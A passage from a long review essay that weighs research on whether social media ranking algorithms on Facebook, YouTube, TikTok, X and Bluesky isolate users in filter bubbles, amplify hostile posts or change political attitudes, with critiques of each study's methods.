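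David Lazer said in Northeastern Global News' *Democrats and Republicans consume very different news content on Facebook, researcher says* that Pages and Groups accounted for much of this segregation. People stay friends with someone whose politics they dislike, but they have no similar reason to follow a Page they disagree with. Some news reached conservatives almost exclusively, while no equivalent set of news reached only liberals, and 97% of the links that Facebook's fact-checkers rated false had conservative audiences.

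*Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (Messing, 2023), a letter to the journal, objects that whether ranking appears to create a filter bubble depends on how links are counted. The score rises after ranking if all links to the same website count as one item, but it hardly moves if each web page counts separately.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose half of the links available to conservatives lead to right-wing news sites and half to conservative videos on YouTube, while liberals' links are split equally between left-wing news sites and liberal videos on YouTube. No page reaches both sides, so the score by page is 1. But YouTube as a whole has a half-conservative audience, so the score by website is only 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Now suppose that ranking cuts YouTube to a fifth of the links on each side, perhaps because videos hosted on Facebook load faster. The score by website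 rises to 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, even though the score by page is still 1 and nobody's news has become more one-sided.

González-Bailón and Lazer replied that even when measured by page, ranking increased segregation among posts from friends and from Pages, and among the users most interested in politics. It greatly reduced segregation among posts from Groups. Messing doesn't dispute the split between friends, Pages and Groups, but emphasises that the effects average out to about zero. González-Bailón and Lazer answer that Facebook's ranking choices still shape what people see in each part of the site. Messing also cites a chronological-feed experiment from the same research project, in which ranking reduced political posts from like-minded sources.

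The page-by-page figures, which González-Bailón and colleagues themselves consider the better guide to segregation, favour Messing's account of the overall effect. But neither side measured the effect of Facebook's suggestions of friends, Pages and Groups, which help determine which posts are available to rank.

Most feeds leaned towards the user's own side, however much ranking contributed to that. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, found that in the summer of 2020 the median American user got 50.4% of their feed from friends, Pages and Groups that shared their politics, and 14.7% from those on the other side. Only about 7% of the median user's feed was political. About a fifth of users (20.6%) got more than three-quarters of their feed from their own side. Nyhan and colleagues call such extreme cases infrequent, which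 is fair as a proportion, but Facebook had 231 million monthly users in the United States, so they amount to roughly 48 million people.

### YouTube, and what bots can and can't establish

In 2020, Facebook's feed still consisted mostly of posts from accounts that people had chosen. YouTube recommends videos from anyone, so its algorithm has more opportunity to narrow what people watch or lead them to videos they weren't looking for. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in 2018 that YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century", because its recommendations seemed to become more extreme with every click. Such a progression is called a "rabbit hole". It goes further than a filter bubble, in which people only need to be shown more of what they already watch.

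Early research mostly supported Tufekci. *Systematic review*, a 2022 review of research on YouTube, included seven studies of extremist content, six of which implicated the site's recommendations. But in 2019 YouTube changed its algorithm to recommend less of what it calls borderline content, and studies of the new algorithm have been much less alarming.

Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, trained 100,000 bots. Each watched 100 videos from one of five bands of the political spectrum, for 30 seconds a video. The researchers then looked at the first video on each bot's homepage. For far-left bots, it leaned left 77% of the time and right 16%. For far-right bots, it leaned right 82% of the time and left 8%.

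The researchers also had the bots follow the "up next" recommendation 20 times. On a scale from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right), the average slant of the very-right videos that the right-wing bots watched went from 0.77 to 0.79, and that of the very-left videos that the left-wing bots watched went from −0.75 to −0.79. So the bots were kept among videos that matched their politics, but those videos became only slightly more extreme. Channels that earlier researchers had listed as conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic never supplied more than 2.5% of recommendations, although about a third of the bots encountered at least one.

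Bots let researchers control what is watched. If two bots differ only in what they watched, a difference in what YouTube offers them must come from their viewing, apart from some random variation. But the viewing is artificial, because very few people watch 100 political videos in a row, and real people skip recommendations that bore them.

Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, studied real viewers instead. In the second half of 2020, 1,181 Americans let a browser extension record the videos they watched and the recommendations beside them, for a median of 133 days. The researchers looked for "alternative" channels, such as those of Joe Rogan and Steven Crowder, and openly extremist ones, such as that of the former Ku Klux Klan leader David Duke. A small minority with high levels of racial and gender resentment did most of the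 watching. They often already subscribed to the channels or arrived through links on other websites. Only 3% of people who subscribed to no such channel watched a video from one after a recommendation.

Chen and colleagues treat this as a minimum and point out that the people most open to radicalisation may have changed before 2019. Like most studies that observe real users, theirs cannot show what the same people would have watched if YouTube had recommended nothing.

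Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) combined the two methods in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They took sequences of 120 watched videos from the browsing records of almost 88,000 Americans. Four bots watched the first 60 videos of one person's sequence, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the 60 videos that the person had watched next. The other three only followed recommendations, for example by always choosing the top video in the sidebar.

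The researchers did this for 125 people, 93 of whom had a far-right viewing history. On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than the ones the person had chosen, and the gap was widest for the heaviest far-right viewers. In another experiment, bots switched from far-right to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost vanished from the sidebar within about 30 videos, though they lingered on the homepage.

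Haroon's study appears to show a bubble and Hosseinmardi's the opposite because they used different comparisons. Haroon's far-right bots had watched only far-right videos, and the top video on their YouTube homepage leaned right about four-fifths of the time. That is very one-sided compared with YouTube as a whole, but somewhat broader than what the bots had been watching.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues compare recommendations with a person's own choices, but that person was also using YouTube and probably picked some of those 60 videos from its recommendations. Years of recommendations may also have helped form the person's taste for partisan videos. The experiment shows that blindly following recommendations would make a far-right viewer's next 60 videos milder, but it can't show what the same person would be watching if YouTube had never recommended anything.

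### TikTok

TikTok gives users even less choice over what they see. Its recommendation algorithm picks the videos that play one after another on the For You page. That makes TikTok a better place than Facebook to look for the kind of isolation that Pariser described. The European Commission began investigating TikTok in 2024, partly over "rabbit hole" effects.

*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) used 68 bots with American internet addresses. A language model judged from each video's description and soundtrack whether it matched the bot's assigned subject and opinion. If it did, the bot watched the video to the end, liked it and bookmarked it. Otherwise the bot moved on after a second or two. The subjects were US politics, vaccines, climate change and the belief that the Earth is flat, with cooking as a neutral comparison.

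In one test, the researchers had 32 bots watch 25 videos on a single polarising subject. For the next 15 days, the bots spent up to about an hour a day on the For You page, where they also watched any cooking videos that appeared. The results depended heavily on the subject. The eight climate bots received six climate videos in total, while the vaccine bots received 126 vaccine videos and the flat-Earth bots received 735 flat-Earth videos. In all three groups, cooking videos eventually dominated the feeds.

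The eight politics bots, however, received 5,117 political videos. TikTok kept sending them politics throughout, mostly from the side they had started on and only occasionally from the other. Their feeds did not become more one-sided over time.

The audit's only sign of drift towards one side comes from four more bots, which watched left-wing and right-wing videos equally. On a scale where −1 means all the political videos are left-leaning, their feeds began at about −0.7 and moved to about −0.8 in nine days. Four accounts are weak evidence for any claim about TikTok's politics, and Pecher and colleagues suspect that events in the news explain at least part of this result. Earlier audits they review, from around the 2024 US election, mostly found a tilt to the right.

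The 5,117 videos are more important for the isolation account. They show that a TikTok user who consistently engages with one political side's videos can get a feed that is mostly politics and mostly from that side, but they don't show how many people behave like that. Real users send the program mixed signals when they laugh at an opponent's video, watch half of something dull or lend the phone to a child. Nobody has yet published the political make-up of everyone's TikTok feeds, as Nyhan and colleagues did for Facebook.

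The older Facebook figures may also be a poor guide to Facebook itself today. González-Bailón and Lazer note that since 2020 Facebook has added posts its algorithm selects from accounts users don't follow, as TikTok does.

### Changing the mix to see whether opinions follow

Nyhan and colleagues also ran the largest direct test of whether one-sided feeds polarise people. They recruited 23,377 American Facebook users. For about half of them, Facebook lowered the ranking of everything from like-minded friends, Pages and Groups between 24 September and 23 December 2020, which included the presidential election.

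Like-minded sources supplied 53.7% of the feed in the control group and 36.2% in the treated group. Sources from the other side, whose share rose from 20.7% to 27.9%, made up less than half of the difference, and sources with no clear leaning made up the rest. People in the treated group were more likely to react to the like-minded posts they still saw.

Their politics did not change measurably. The researchers had named eight outcomes in advance, including affective polarisation, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. Seven of the estimated effects were no larger than 0.03 SD in either direction, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on all eight outcomes. The largest estimate, for voting and candidate ratings, was a shift of 0.056 SD towards more partisan answers, which was not statistically significant.

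That is strong evidence about this treatment, but the treatment was weaker than it looks in percentage terms. The average treated user saw about 255 posts a day. About 71 of these came from the other side, compared with about 55 in the control group. If the usual 7% of those 16 extra posts were political, people gained roughly one opposing political post a day. The treatment also removed about 51 like-minded posts a day, of which three or four would be political at the same rate. Changes this small were unlikely to change many minds during a presidential election, when people were also hearing about politics from television, family and friends.

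The economist Ro'ee Levy tested more concentrated exposure to partisan news in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (2021). In early 2018, Levy recruited about 37,500 American Facebook users and randomly offered them up to four liberal news outlets to follow, up to four conservative ones, or none. Roughly half of those offered outlets followed at least one, and the news sites they visited shifted towards the slant of the outlets they followed. About 17,600 participants answered a survey two months later.

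People who were offered outlets from the opposing side were less hostile to the other party than those offered outlets from their own side. The difference was 0.03 SD on an index of affective polarisation, or about 0.06 SD for people who followed the outlets. Their opinions on political issues did not change. This fits poorly with Sunstein's account, which implies that those opinions should change first.

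Levy's experiment also produced some of the clearest evidence that Facebook's ranking filtered opposing news. When people followed an outlet from the opposing side, Facebook showed them fewer of its posts than it showed people who followed an outlet from their own side. Because these users had chosen to follow the opposing outlets, their choice of whom to follow can't explain the shortfall.

In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (2018), Chris Bail and colleagues got a different result on Twitter. In late 2017, they surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. They then randomly chose some of these users and offered them $11 to follow a bot for a month. The bot retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media organisations and campaign groups with opposing political views.

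Republicans who received the offer became more conservative by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale (0.11 SD). The estimated effect was 0.6 points (0.59 SD) for Republicans who followed the bot and paid full attention to it. Democrats moved slightly to the left, but the shift was too small to distinguish from no change.

Levy's volunteers warmed to their opponents and Bail's Republicans pulled away for several reasons. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* points to the material used. Levy used news outlets, while much of what Bail's bot retweeted came from politicians and commentators, who are more likely to attack the other side. Levy also found an effect on feelings about the other party, while Bail found one on policy views, so the same person could in principle have shown both. Bail's result comes from a few hundred Republicans on one platform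 in one month.

Opposing views do not seem to backfire as a general rule. *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side* (2022) found few backfire effects even with strongly slanted news, and Nyhan and colleagues found none in a much larger sample, although their dose was far smaller. Still, Bail's finding is a reason not to assume that adding opposing posts to a feed is harmless. The provocation account can explain that finding more easily than the isolation account.

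All three experiments exposed people to more opposing views. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead made recommendations more one-sided. They built a copy of YouTube and ran four experiments on it with 8,883 people. In three of the four, participants watched a first video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more. After each video, some participants saw two recommendations from each side, while others saw three that agreed with the video they had just watched and one that disagreed.

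The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but hardly changed their attitudes. Liberals picked liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than they did from balanced sets, and conservatives picked them 12 points less often. In one of the three experiments, conservatives shifted to the right by 0.03 on a policy scale from 0 to 1, and moderates who started with a conservative video shifted by 0.05. Nearly all the other effects on attitudes were too small to distinguish from zero. The fourth experiment tested for a rabbit-hole effect by showing people a fixed series of videos that became steadily more extreme. This series changed their opinions no more than one that stayed equally extreme throughout.

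The sessions averaged only 23 minutes, but that was long enough for the experiments to detect a small change in opinion. Moderates moved towards the side taken by the first video they were given. The slant of the recommendations usually didn't produce such a change.

### Small groups, other subjects and longer periods

These are averages, so they could hide a larger effect on a small group. If a one-sided feed moved 5% of users by half a standard deviation and had no effect on anyone else, the average effect would be 0.025 SD, well inside the range that Nyhan and colleagues could not exclude. They looked for such groups by estimating 272 subgroup effects, including effects on people who already had very one-sided feeds, and none was statistically significant.

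That makes it unlikely that the 48 million or so Americans with heavily one-sided feeds would have responded much more than everyone else, but it is weak evidence about a very small group. Hosseinmardi and colleagues classed only 1.12% of the viewing histories they studied as far-right. The same proportion of Nyhan's sample would be about 260 people, and with 130 in each arm an experiment can reliably detect only effects of about 0.35 SD or more. People who consume a lot of extremist material may also be the least willing to install a researcher's software or answer five surveys, so the isolation account remains largely untested for them.

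Another objection is that party labels are too crude. Nyhan and colleagues classified sources by the politics of the people behind them or following them, and did not look at what the posts said. A conservative uncle's fishing photos therefore counted as exposure to the other side for a liberal, and a liberal friend's angry post about a Republican speech counted as like-minded. More importantly, a feed can be balanced between the parties and still carry only one view of vaccines, a war or a diet. Pecher and colleagues are unusual in having looked beyond party politics, and their findings there were mostly reassuring, since TikTok soon replaced vaccine and climate videos with recipes. But their bots were also set up to show an interest in cooking, so TikTok had something else to show them, which it might not have for a person obsessed with one subject.

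The objection about time is harder to answer. Three months is long for an experiment, but cutting like-minded posts by a third for one autumn would not necessarily undo the effects of ten years of feeds. It may also be that making feeds more one-sided polarises people even though making them less one-sided does not depolarise them. Nyhan and colleagues raise this possibility, and say they chose to reduce like-minded posts rather than increase them partly for ethical reasons. Liu and colleagues did increase the slant, but only for minutes. Neither study tested the most worrying case, a feed that becomes more one-sided over years. One small piece of evidence against that worry is that people who had been on Facebook for longer did not respond differently to the change from people who had joined more recently.

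Parts of the isolation account hold up. Most Americans' Facebook feeds leaned towards their own side, and tens of millions of people saw little else. Ranking caused some of this narrowing, most clearly when Facebook held back opposing news that Levy's volunteers had signed up for. TikTok will keep showing a user one side of politics for as long as they engage with it. Seeing opposing news can also make people feel slightly warmer towards the other party.

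The filter-bubble account does not explain how most people come to hold more extreme views. On Facebook, friends, Pages and Groups narrowed the news people saw more than ranking did, and none of these experiments made people's policy views more moderate by showing them more of the other side. If ranking does polarise many people within weeks or months, it probably does so in some way other than by showing them fewer opposing views.

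## Does ranking favour hostile posts, and do users want them?

Under the provocation account, feeds keep showing people hostile posts because those posts get replies, which could polarise people even if ranking doesn't hide opposing views. Defenders of ranking can accept that angry posts get many replies and still argue that people reply to what interests them. Critics therefore have to show both that ranked feeds contain more hostility than the alternatives and that users don't want it.

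### Amplification depends on the comparison

Auditors usually express amplification as a ratio. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, compare X's ranked For You tab with its chronological Following tab:

**amplification = (share of For You posts of some kind ÷ share of Following posts of that kind − 1) × 100%**

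They calculate both shares for each account on each day, then average over days and then over accounts, so heavier scrolling doesn't give an account more weight. An amplification of 0% means the two feeds contain such posts equally often. In their data, 14.0% of Following posts and about 18.5% of For You posts set social groups against each other in a moral conflict, which is an amplification of 32%.

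A large percentage increase in a rare type of post can add few posts to a feed. Ranking amplified toxic posts, meaning rude or abusive ones, the most, by 39%. But they made up only 3.9% of the Following feed, so ranking added about 1.5 in every hundred posts. It amplified political posts by only 14%, but they already made up 38% of the Following feed, so it added more than five in every hundred.

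A bigger difficulty is that the two tabs differ in more than their order, because For You also contains strangers' posts, as Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) note in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In an invented example, suppose that 10% of the posts from accounts someone follows are hostile. Ranking favours livelier posts, so 12% of the followed posts that reach For You are hostile. The other half of For You comes from strangers, and 20% of those posts are hostile. The whole feed is then 16% hostile, which is an amplification of 60%. An auditor who looked only at posts from followed accounts would report an amplification of only 20%. The 60% figure measures the change for someone who switches tabs, while the 20% figure isolates the program's choice among posts from accounts the user follows.

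The chronological feed is not a neutral baseline either. It gives the most space to whoever posts most often, and the ranked feed has already influenced it. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) points out that people tend to follow accounts they first saw in the ranked feed, and that writers may learn to produce what the ranking rewards. If ranking made everybody's posts angrier, both feeds would contain more anger and the ratio between them might not change.

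### Angry posts on Twitter and X

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues had 806 American Twitter users install a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets in their ranked feed and hid them from view. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about every tweet, with the two sets shuffled together.

| Measure | Ranked feed minus chronological feed |
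|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 SD |
| Partisanship (political tweets) | +0.24 SD |
| Hostility towards an opposing side (political tweets) | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 SD |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 SD |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 SD |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 SD |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 SD |
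| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 SD |

Compared with the chronological feed, Twitter's ranking raised the share of political tweets that expressed anger from 52% to 62%, and the share that expressed hostility towards an opposing side from 38% to 46%. It also raised the share that came from the reader's political opponents from 11% to 16%. The provocation account predicts this increase, whereas the isolation account predicts a decrease.

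Milli and colleagues also had the language model GPT-4 judge the same tweets and found a similar pattern, which suggests that the result wasn't just due to readers being quick to see anger in their opponents' tweets. The effect on readers' feelings is less certain. Participants reported how each tweet made them feel about each side immediately after reading it, and those feelings may not last the day. Participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users overall, although both left-leaning and right-leaning participants felt worse about the other side.

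Morosini and colleagues tested X's ranking again from 5 to 28 November 2024, without human users. They ran 1,120 accounts, and on each one the language model GPT-4o played one of 14 characters whose age, location, education and politics came from census and survey data. Each account opened X eight times a day for about ten minutes, four times on each tab, and the model chose whether to like a post, follow its author, read the replies or move on. Unlike most earlier bots, which followed fixed scripts, these responded to the content of posts.

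The agents could not write replies, so angry replies of their own can't explain why For You showed them more toxic and divisive posts, although the ranker had learned from the replies of millions of real users. The accounts were also new, and the three weeks began on the day of a presidential election, so the percentages may not hold for established users in a quieter month. Because For You also adds posts from accounts the agents didn't follow, the percentages measure the effect of switching tabs rather than the effect of reordering alone.

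The averages combine very different results for left- and right-leaning agents. For left-leaning agents, toxic posts were 80% more common in For You than in Following. For right-leaning agents, there was no detectable difference (−4%, with a confidence interval from −17% to +12%). These percentages compare each group's For You feed with its own Following tab, so right-leaning agents didn't necessarily have the more civil feed. The accounts they followed may have posted more toxic material to begin with.

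### Three feeds on Bluesky

Outside auditors of X cannot change how it ranks posts, but Bluesky, a smaller network that resembles Twitter, lets anyone build a feed. Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026) used this to compare three feeds of their own design in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*. They randomly assigned 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans to one of the feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological, and the third, which they call "diversified extremity", was meant to reduce the influence of extreme users.

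Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that moral outrage and political content were about 37% more common in the engagement-based feed than in the chronological one before the election, and nearly 80% more common after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) puts the increase in political posts after the election at 57.3%, so the nearly 80% figure is presumably for outrage.

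People with the engagement-based feed came to think that their network disliked the other party more. They were also less accurate at judging how acceptable other users found toxic posts, though the university's two accounts disagree about the direction of the error. According to Kellogg Insight, they thought their network was less tolerant of toxicity than it was, perhaps because toxic posts tend to appear alongside many objections.

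In the Bluesky study, users' own posting, liking and sharing did not change significantly. This is more reassuring than the findings of *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning*, which reports four studies with 7,295 participants. In its simulations, a feed full of moral and emotional political posts made people overestimate how normal such posts were, and this was associated with a stronger intention to write them. The Bluesky result should count for more because it measured real behaviour over eight weeks, not intentions stated in a simulation. However, hardly anyone in that study engaged with such posts under any of the feeds, so there was little behaviour to measure.

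The diversified feed also started from posts each user was likely to engage with, but scored them differently. It penalised "super posters", people who had posted more than five times in 24 hours, which is roughly the most active 1%. The count restarted every day. According to the supplement to Brady and colleagues' paper, the feed also ranked toxic posts lower and constructive ones higher, as classified by Google's Perspective software. Some of the fall in toxicity was therefore built in, and the experiment doesn't show how much the penalty on super posters achieved by itself. Kellogg Insight instead presents the feed as limiting the most active accounts without judging content.

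After the election, people with the diversified feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than people with the engagement-based feed did, a result that the feed's design did not guarantee. Brady takes this as evidence that platforms may not have to choose between calmer feeds and contented users. The result is good evidence that users were more content, but it is weak evidence about whether they would come back as often without being told to, which a commercial platform would want to know. The study required everyone to log in twice a day and to post, like, share or comment at least three times a week. Bluesky's users also lean left, so many of them probably saw less of the other party than they would have on X.

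### Do right-leaning accounts gain from their politics or their style?

Morosini and colleagues found that For You contained more right-leaning posts than Following did, by 22% for left-leaning agents and 25% for right-leaning agents. There was no such increase in left-leaning posts for left-leaning agents, and right-leaning agents got 17% fewer of them in For You. Personalisation can't easily explain why both groups got more posts from the right. The result for right-leaning agents does resemble a filter bubble, though, because For You showed them more posts from their own side and fewer from the other.

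In a randomised experiment on about two million users, published in 2022, Twitter's researchers and academic colleagues found that ranking already favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources before Musk owned the company. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, tried to find out why by reanalysing the tweets that Milli and colleagues had collected in 2023. They matched the 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones and, for each account, counted how many of the 376 had its tweets in each feed.

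Musk's account appeared in 94 chronological feeds and 179 ranked ones. Ranking also showed the Hodgetwins, a pair of conservative commentators, to 39 more people, while it showed the Associated Press to 40 fewer and the New York Times to 33 fewer. This could be a gain for the right or, equally, a gain for provocateurs over news organisations.

To separate the two, the researchers used a language model to label tweets that stirred up conflict as "agitating". These made up 30% of tweets from the average right-leaning account, 22% from the average left-leaning one and 12% from accounts with no clear leaning. Musk had also replied to or retweeted 99 of the right-leaning accounts, about twice as many as expected if politics made no difference, and 28 of the left-leaning ones, about half the expected number. In a regression on 2,667 accounts, agitating tweets and attention from Musk were both associated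 with greater exposure in the ranked feed. Once these and other features, such as verification, were held constant, right-leaning accounts got no more exposure than neutral ones.

Efstratiou and colleagues conclude that right-leaning accounts gained because of their behaviour, not their politics. The finding on agitating tweets supports this conclusion and fits a formula that rewards replies. Musk's attention is harder to classify as behaviour. If he replied to people because they were conservative, then controlling for his replies removes part of a political advantage. Left-leaning accounts still lost exposure after all the adjustments, so style does not explain the whole gap. The regression explains only about a quarter of the variation between accounts, and because it is correlational, it can't show what would happen if a given account changed its tone.

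### Wanted posts and answered posts

Extra anger in a ranked feed doesn't prove that users object to it, since somebody who follows a columnist may enjoy her angriest posts most. Milli and colleagues therefore asked participants about each tweet whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it. Participants wanted the political tweets chosen by the ranking less than tweets chosen only for being recent, so engagement was not a good guide to which political tweets they wanted.

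Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked people about their values rather than about individual posts. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 American users of X, chosen to match the country's mix of sex, ethnicity and party. A survey measured how much each person cared about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and security, and a language model labelled the values that posts expressed. The researchers then estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in For You. They left out posts from accounts the user didn't follow, so their result covers only how the feed selects posts from followed accounts.

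They used a rank correlation to compare the algorithm's ordering of values with the user's. It is 1 when the two orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

| Correlation with the user's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts by accounts they follow | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Posts that ranking amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
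| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People followed accounts that broadly shared their values, but X's ranking then tended to favour the posts that fitted those values less well. It promoted posts about following rules, keeping society secure and respecting tradition, and demoted posts about caring for others. The tendency was weak, with an overall correlation of −0.15. When Epstein and colleagues repeated the study, the correlation was again clearly negative for Democrats (−0.20) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.04). There is therefore good evidence of a gap between the parties, but not of a mismatch for Republicans.

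Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. Replies made up only 6.8% of the reactions they recorded, but the 2023 code weighted a reply 27 times as heavily as a like. If all the other reactions had been likes, replies would have supplied about two-thirds of the total weight. With the August 2026 weights, which count a reply as ten likes, they would supply about 42%. On this explanation, Democrats reply to posts that offend their values, X's ranking shows them more such posts, and they reply again. Republicans reply to posts nearer their own values, so the same process moves their feeds less far from those values.

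The evidence for this loop is thin. The data include 961 reactions by 149 participants, and if 6.8% of those were replies, the reply figures rest on about 65 replies. The researchers call for an experiment to test the explanation. In the paper's figures, only Democrats engaged more with content they disagreed with, and only through replies. Members of both parties liked and reposted what matched their values. A news article about the work, Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), goes further than these figures in reporting that users engage more with content they disagree with.

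The data of Milli, Morosini and Epstein also all predate X's switch to the Grok-based ranker, and the lower reply weight might have made today's feeds less confrontational.

### The case for trusting engagement

Economists have traditionally preferred to judge what people want by what they do. Survey answers may not predict behaviour, and people may say what they think a researcher hopes to hear or what reflects well on them. Someone who claims to want fewer political rows but reads them every night could be describing the person they would like to be. Twitter's internal experiments found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed than with the chronological one. Even by the survey answers in Milli and colleagues' audit, the ranked feed did slightly better overall. Its tweets made people a little happier as well as angrier, and participants wanted them slightly more, but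 the feed clearly failed on political tweets.

Replies can also be defended. Epstein and colleagues measured whether a post matched the user's values, which doesn't show whether the exchange was hostile. A Democrat who politely questions a post about tradition counts as engaging with a mismatched post, just like one who insults its author. Anyone who worries about isolation should want some of those conversations, and a feed that matched its user's values perfectly would prevent most of them.

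People who use social media heavily are more likely to prefer ranked feeds. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, from September 2026, found that 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest users, 38% preferred chronological feeds and 44% algorithmic ones. In that group, stated preferences match behaviour, which helps the defence of ranking. But people who strongly dislike ranked feeds may have cut down or left, and habit may have shaped the preferences of those who stayed. The poll also asked about feeds in general, and a person can prefer a ranked feed for its jokes and recipes while disliking the political posts it selects.

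*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023) tested more directly whether survey answers are only good intentions. It compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the recommendations based on their actual preferences, and enjoyed them more. But afterwards they felt that their time had been less well spent, and they were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. If their stated ideals were only good intentions, following them should not have made the service more attractive. The feeling that time was well spent is also self-reported, but the result does at least separate enjoying a post from being glad to have read it.

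### What would happen if feeds followed stated preferences

Milli and colleagues simulated such a feed from participants' existing answers. Each participant had rated about twenty tweets, and they scored a "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1. The ten highest-scoring tweets made up the new feed, with ties broken at random. These tweets expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety, and more happiness, than those in Twitter's ranked feed. They were also less partisan and contained less political hostility.

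Nearly all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents, along with the hostility those tweets directed at the reader's own side. Hostility towards the opponents was about as common as before. An algorithm that followed participants' answers might therefore create an echo chamber, which the engagement-based ranking had not done. Participants' feelings about the two sides after reading did not differ significantly between the two rankings.

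This need not happen with every kind of group. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with earlier research on Facebook, in which ranking by engagement favoured people of the user's own race or religion and ranking by stated preferences reduced that bias. People may favour their own race on impulse but reject that preference when asked, whereas they are often willing to state a preference for their own party.

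Asking users about their values rather than about individual posts might avoid some of the problem. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built controls that let people set how much weight a feed gives to different values, and tested them in experiments with 141 and 250 participants. The resulting feeds matched people's stated values and differed substantially from the original engagement-driven feeds. Epstein, who worked on both projects, warned in Stanford HAI's article that reranking by stated values could produce feeds that do little more than echo personal tastes.

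Milli and colleagues also made a small change to their simulated feed. Many tweets tied because there were only three possible scores, so they put tweets without political hostility first instead of breaking ties at random. This greatly reduced hostile content without increasing exposure to the user's own side. However, it added a judgement that users had not made, that the less hostile of two equally wanted tweets is better. The test also made it hard for opposing views to do well, because each person's feed drew on only about twenty tweets, and Twitter had picked half of them for engagement. People might welcome civil posts from the other side if a feed offered them, but such posts may have been scarce in the pool.

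## Does switching the algorithm off or on change political attitudes?

People can scroll past an angry post without changing their minds, so showing whether ranking affects their politics requires a randomised experiment. Outsiders could not change Facebook's feeds, so the first large tests depended on its owner, Meta.

Meta agreed to the experiments before the 2020 US presidential election, after claims that its algorithms had influenced voters in 2016. It partnered with Talia Stroud, a communication scholar at the University of Texas at Austin, and Joshua Tucker, a political scientist at New York University, according to UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023). Stroud and Tucker chose 15 more academics to work with Meta's researchers. The experiment in which Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded posts was part of this project. Of three others,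 one removed the ranking, one removed reshared posts, and one paid people to leave the platforms.

### Removing the ranking on Facebook and Instagram

Andrew Guess and colleagues gave randomly chosen volunteers a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December 2020, while a control group kept the ranked one. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports that people with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on both platforms and were less active there. They used TikTok and YouTube for some of that time instead, according to Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023).

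Sources that leaned towards the user's political opponents supplied a slightly larger share of Facebook's ranked feed (20.7%) than of the chronological one (18.7%). The share from like-minded sources was also lower in the chronological feed, at 48.1% compared with 53.7%, while moderate friends and sources with mixed audiences supplied more. The chronological feed contained more political posts and over two-thirds more content from sources classed as untrustworthy, but almost half of the uncivil content was gone.

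The last two changes were small in absolute terms. Untrustworthy sources and uncivil posts each made up about 3% of what the control group saw on Facebook, according to figures the economist Cunningham (2023) collected. So the chronological feed added about two posts from untrustworthy sources in every hundred and removed one or two uncivil ones. The changes could also have offset each other, since fewer insults might make people warmer towards their opponents while more political content might make them colder.

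Guess's team found no significant change in affective polarisation, polarisation over policy issues, political knowledge or turnout. For affective polarisation, the estimate was smaller than 0.03 SD, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.03 SD on either side. If ratings of the other party have an SD of 20 degrees, 0.03 SD is 0.6 of a degree. Cunningham complains that most people discussing these results asked only whether there was "an effect", without saying how large an effect the experiments could have missed. He also notes that the treatment lasted three months, but the researchers measured attitudes after about six weeks on average.

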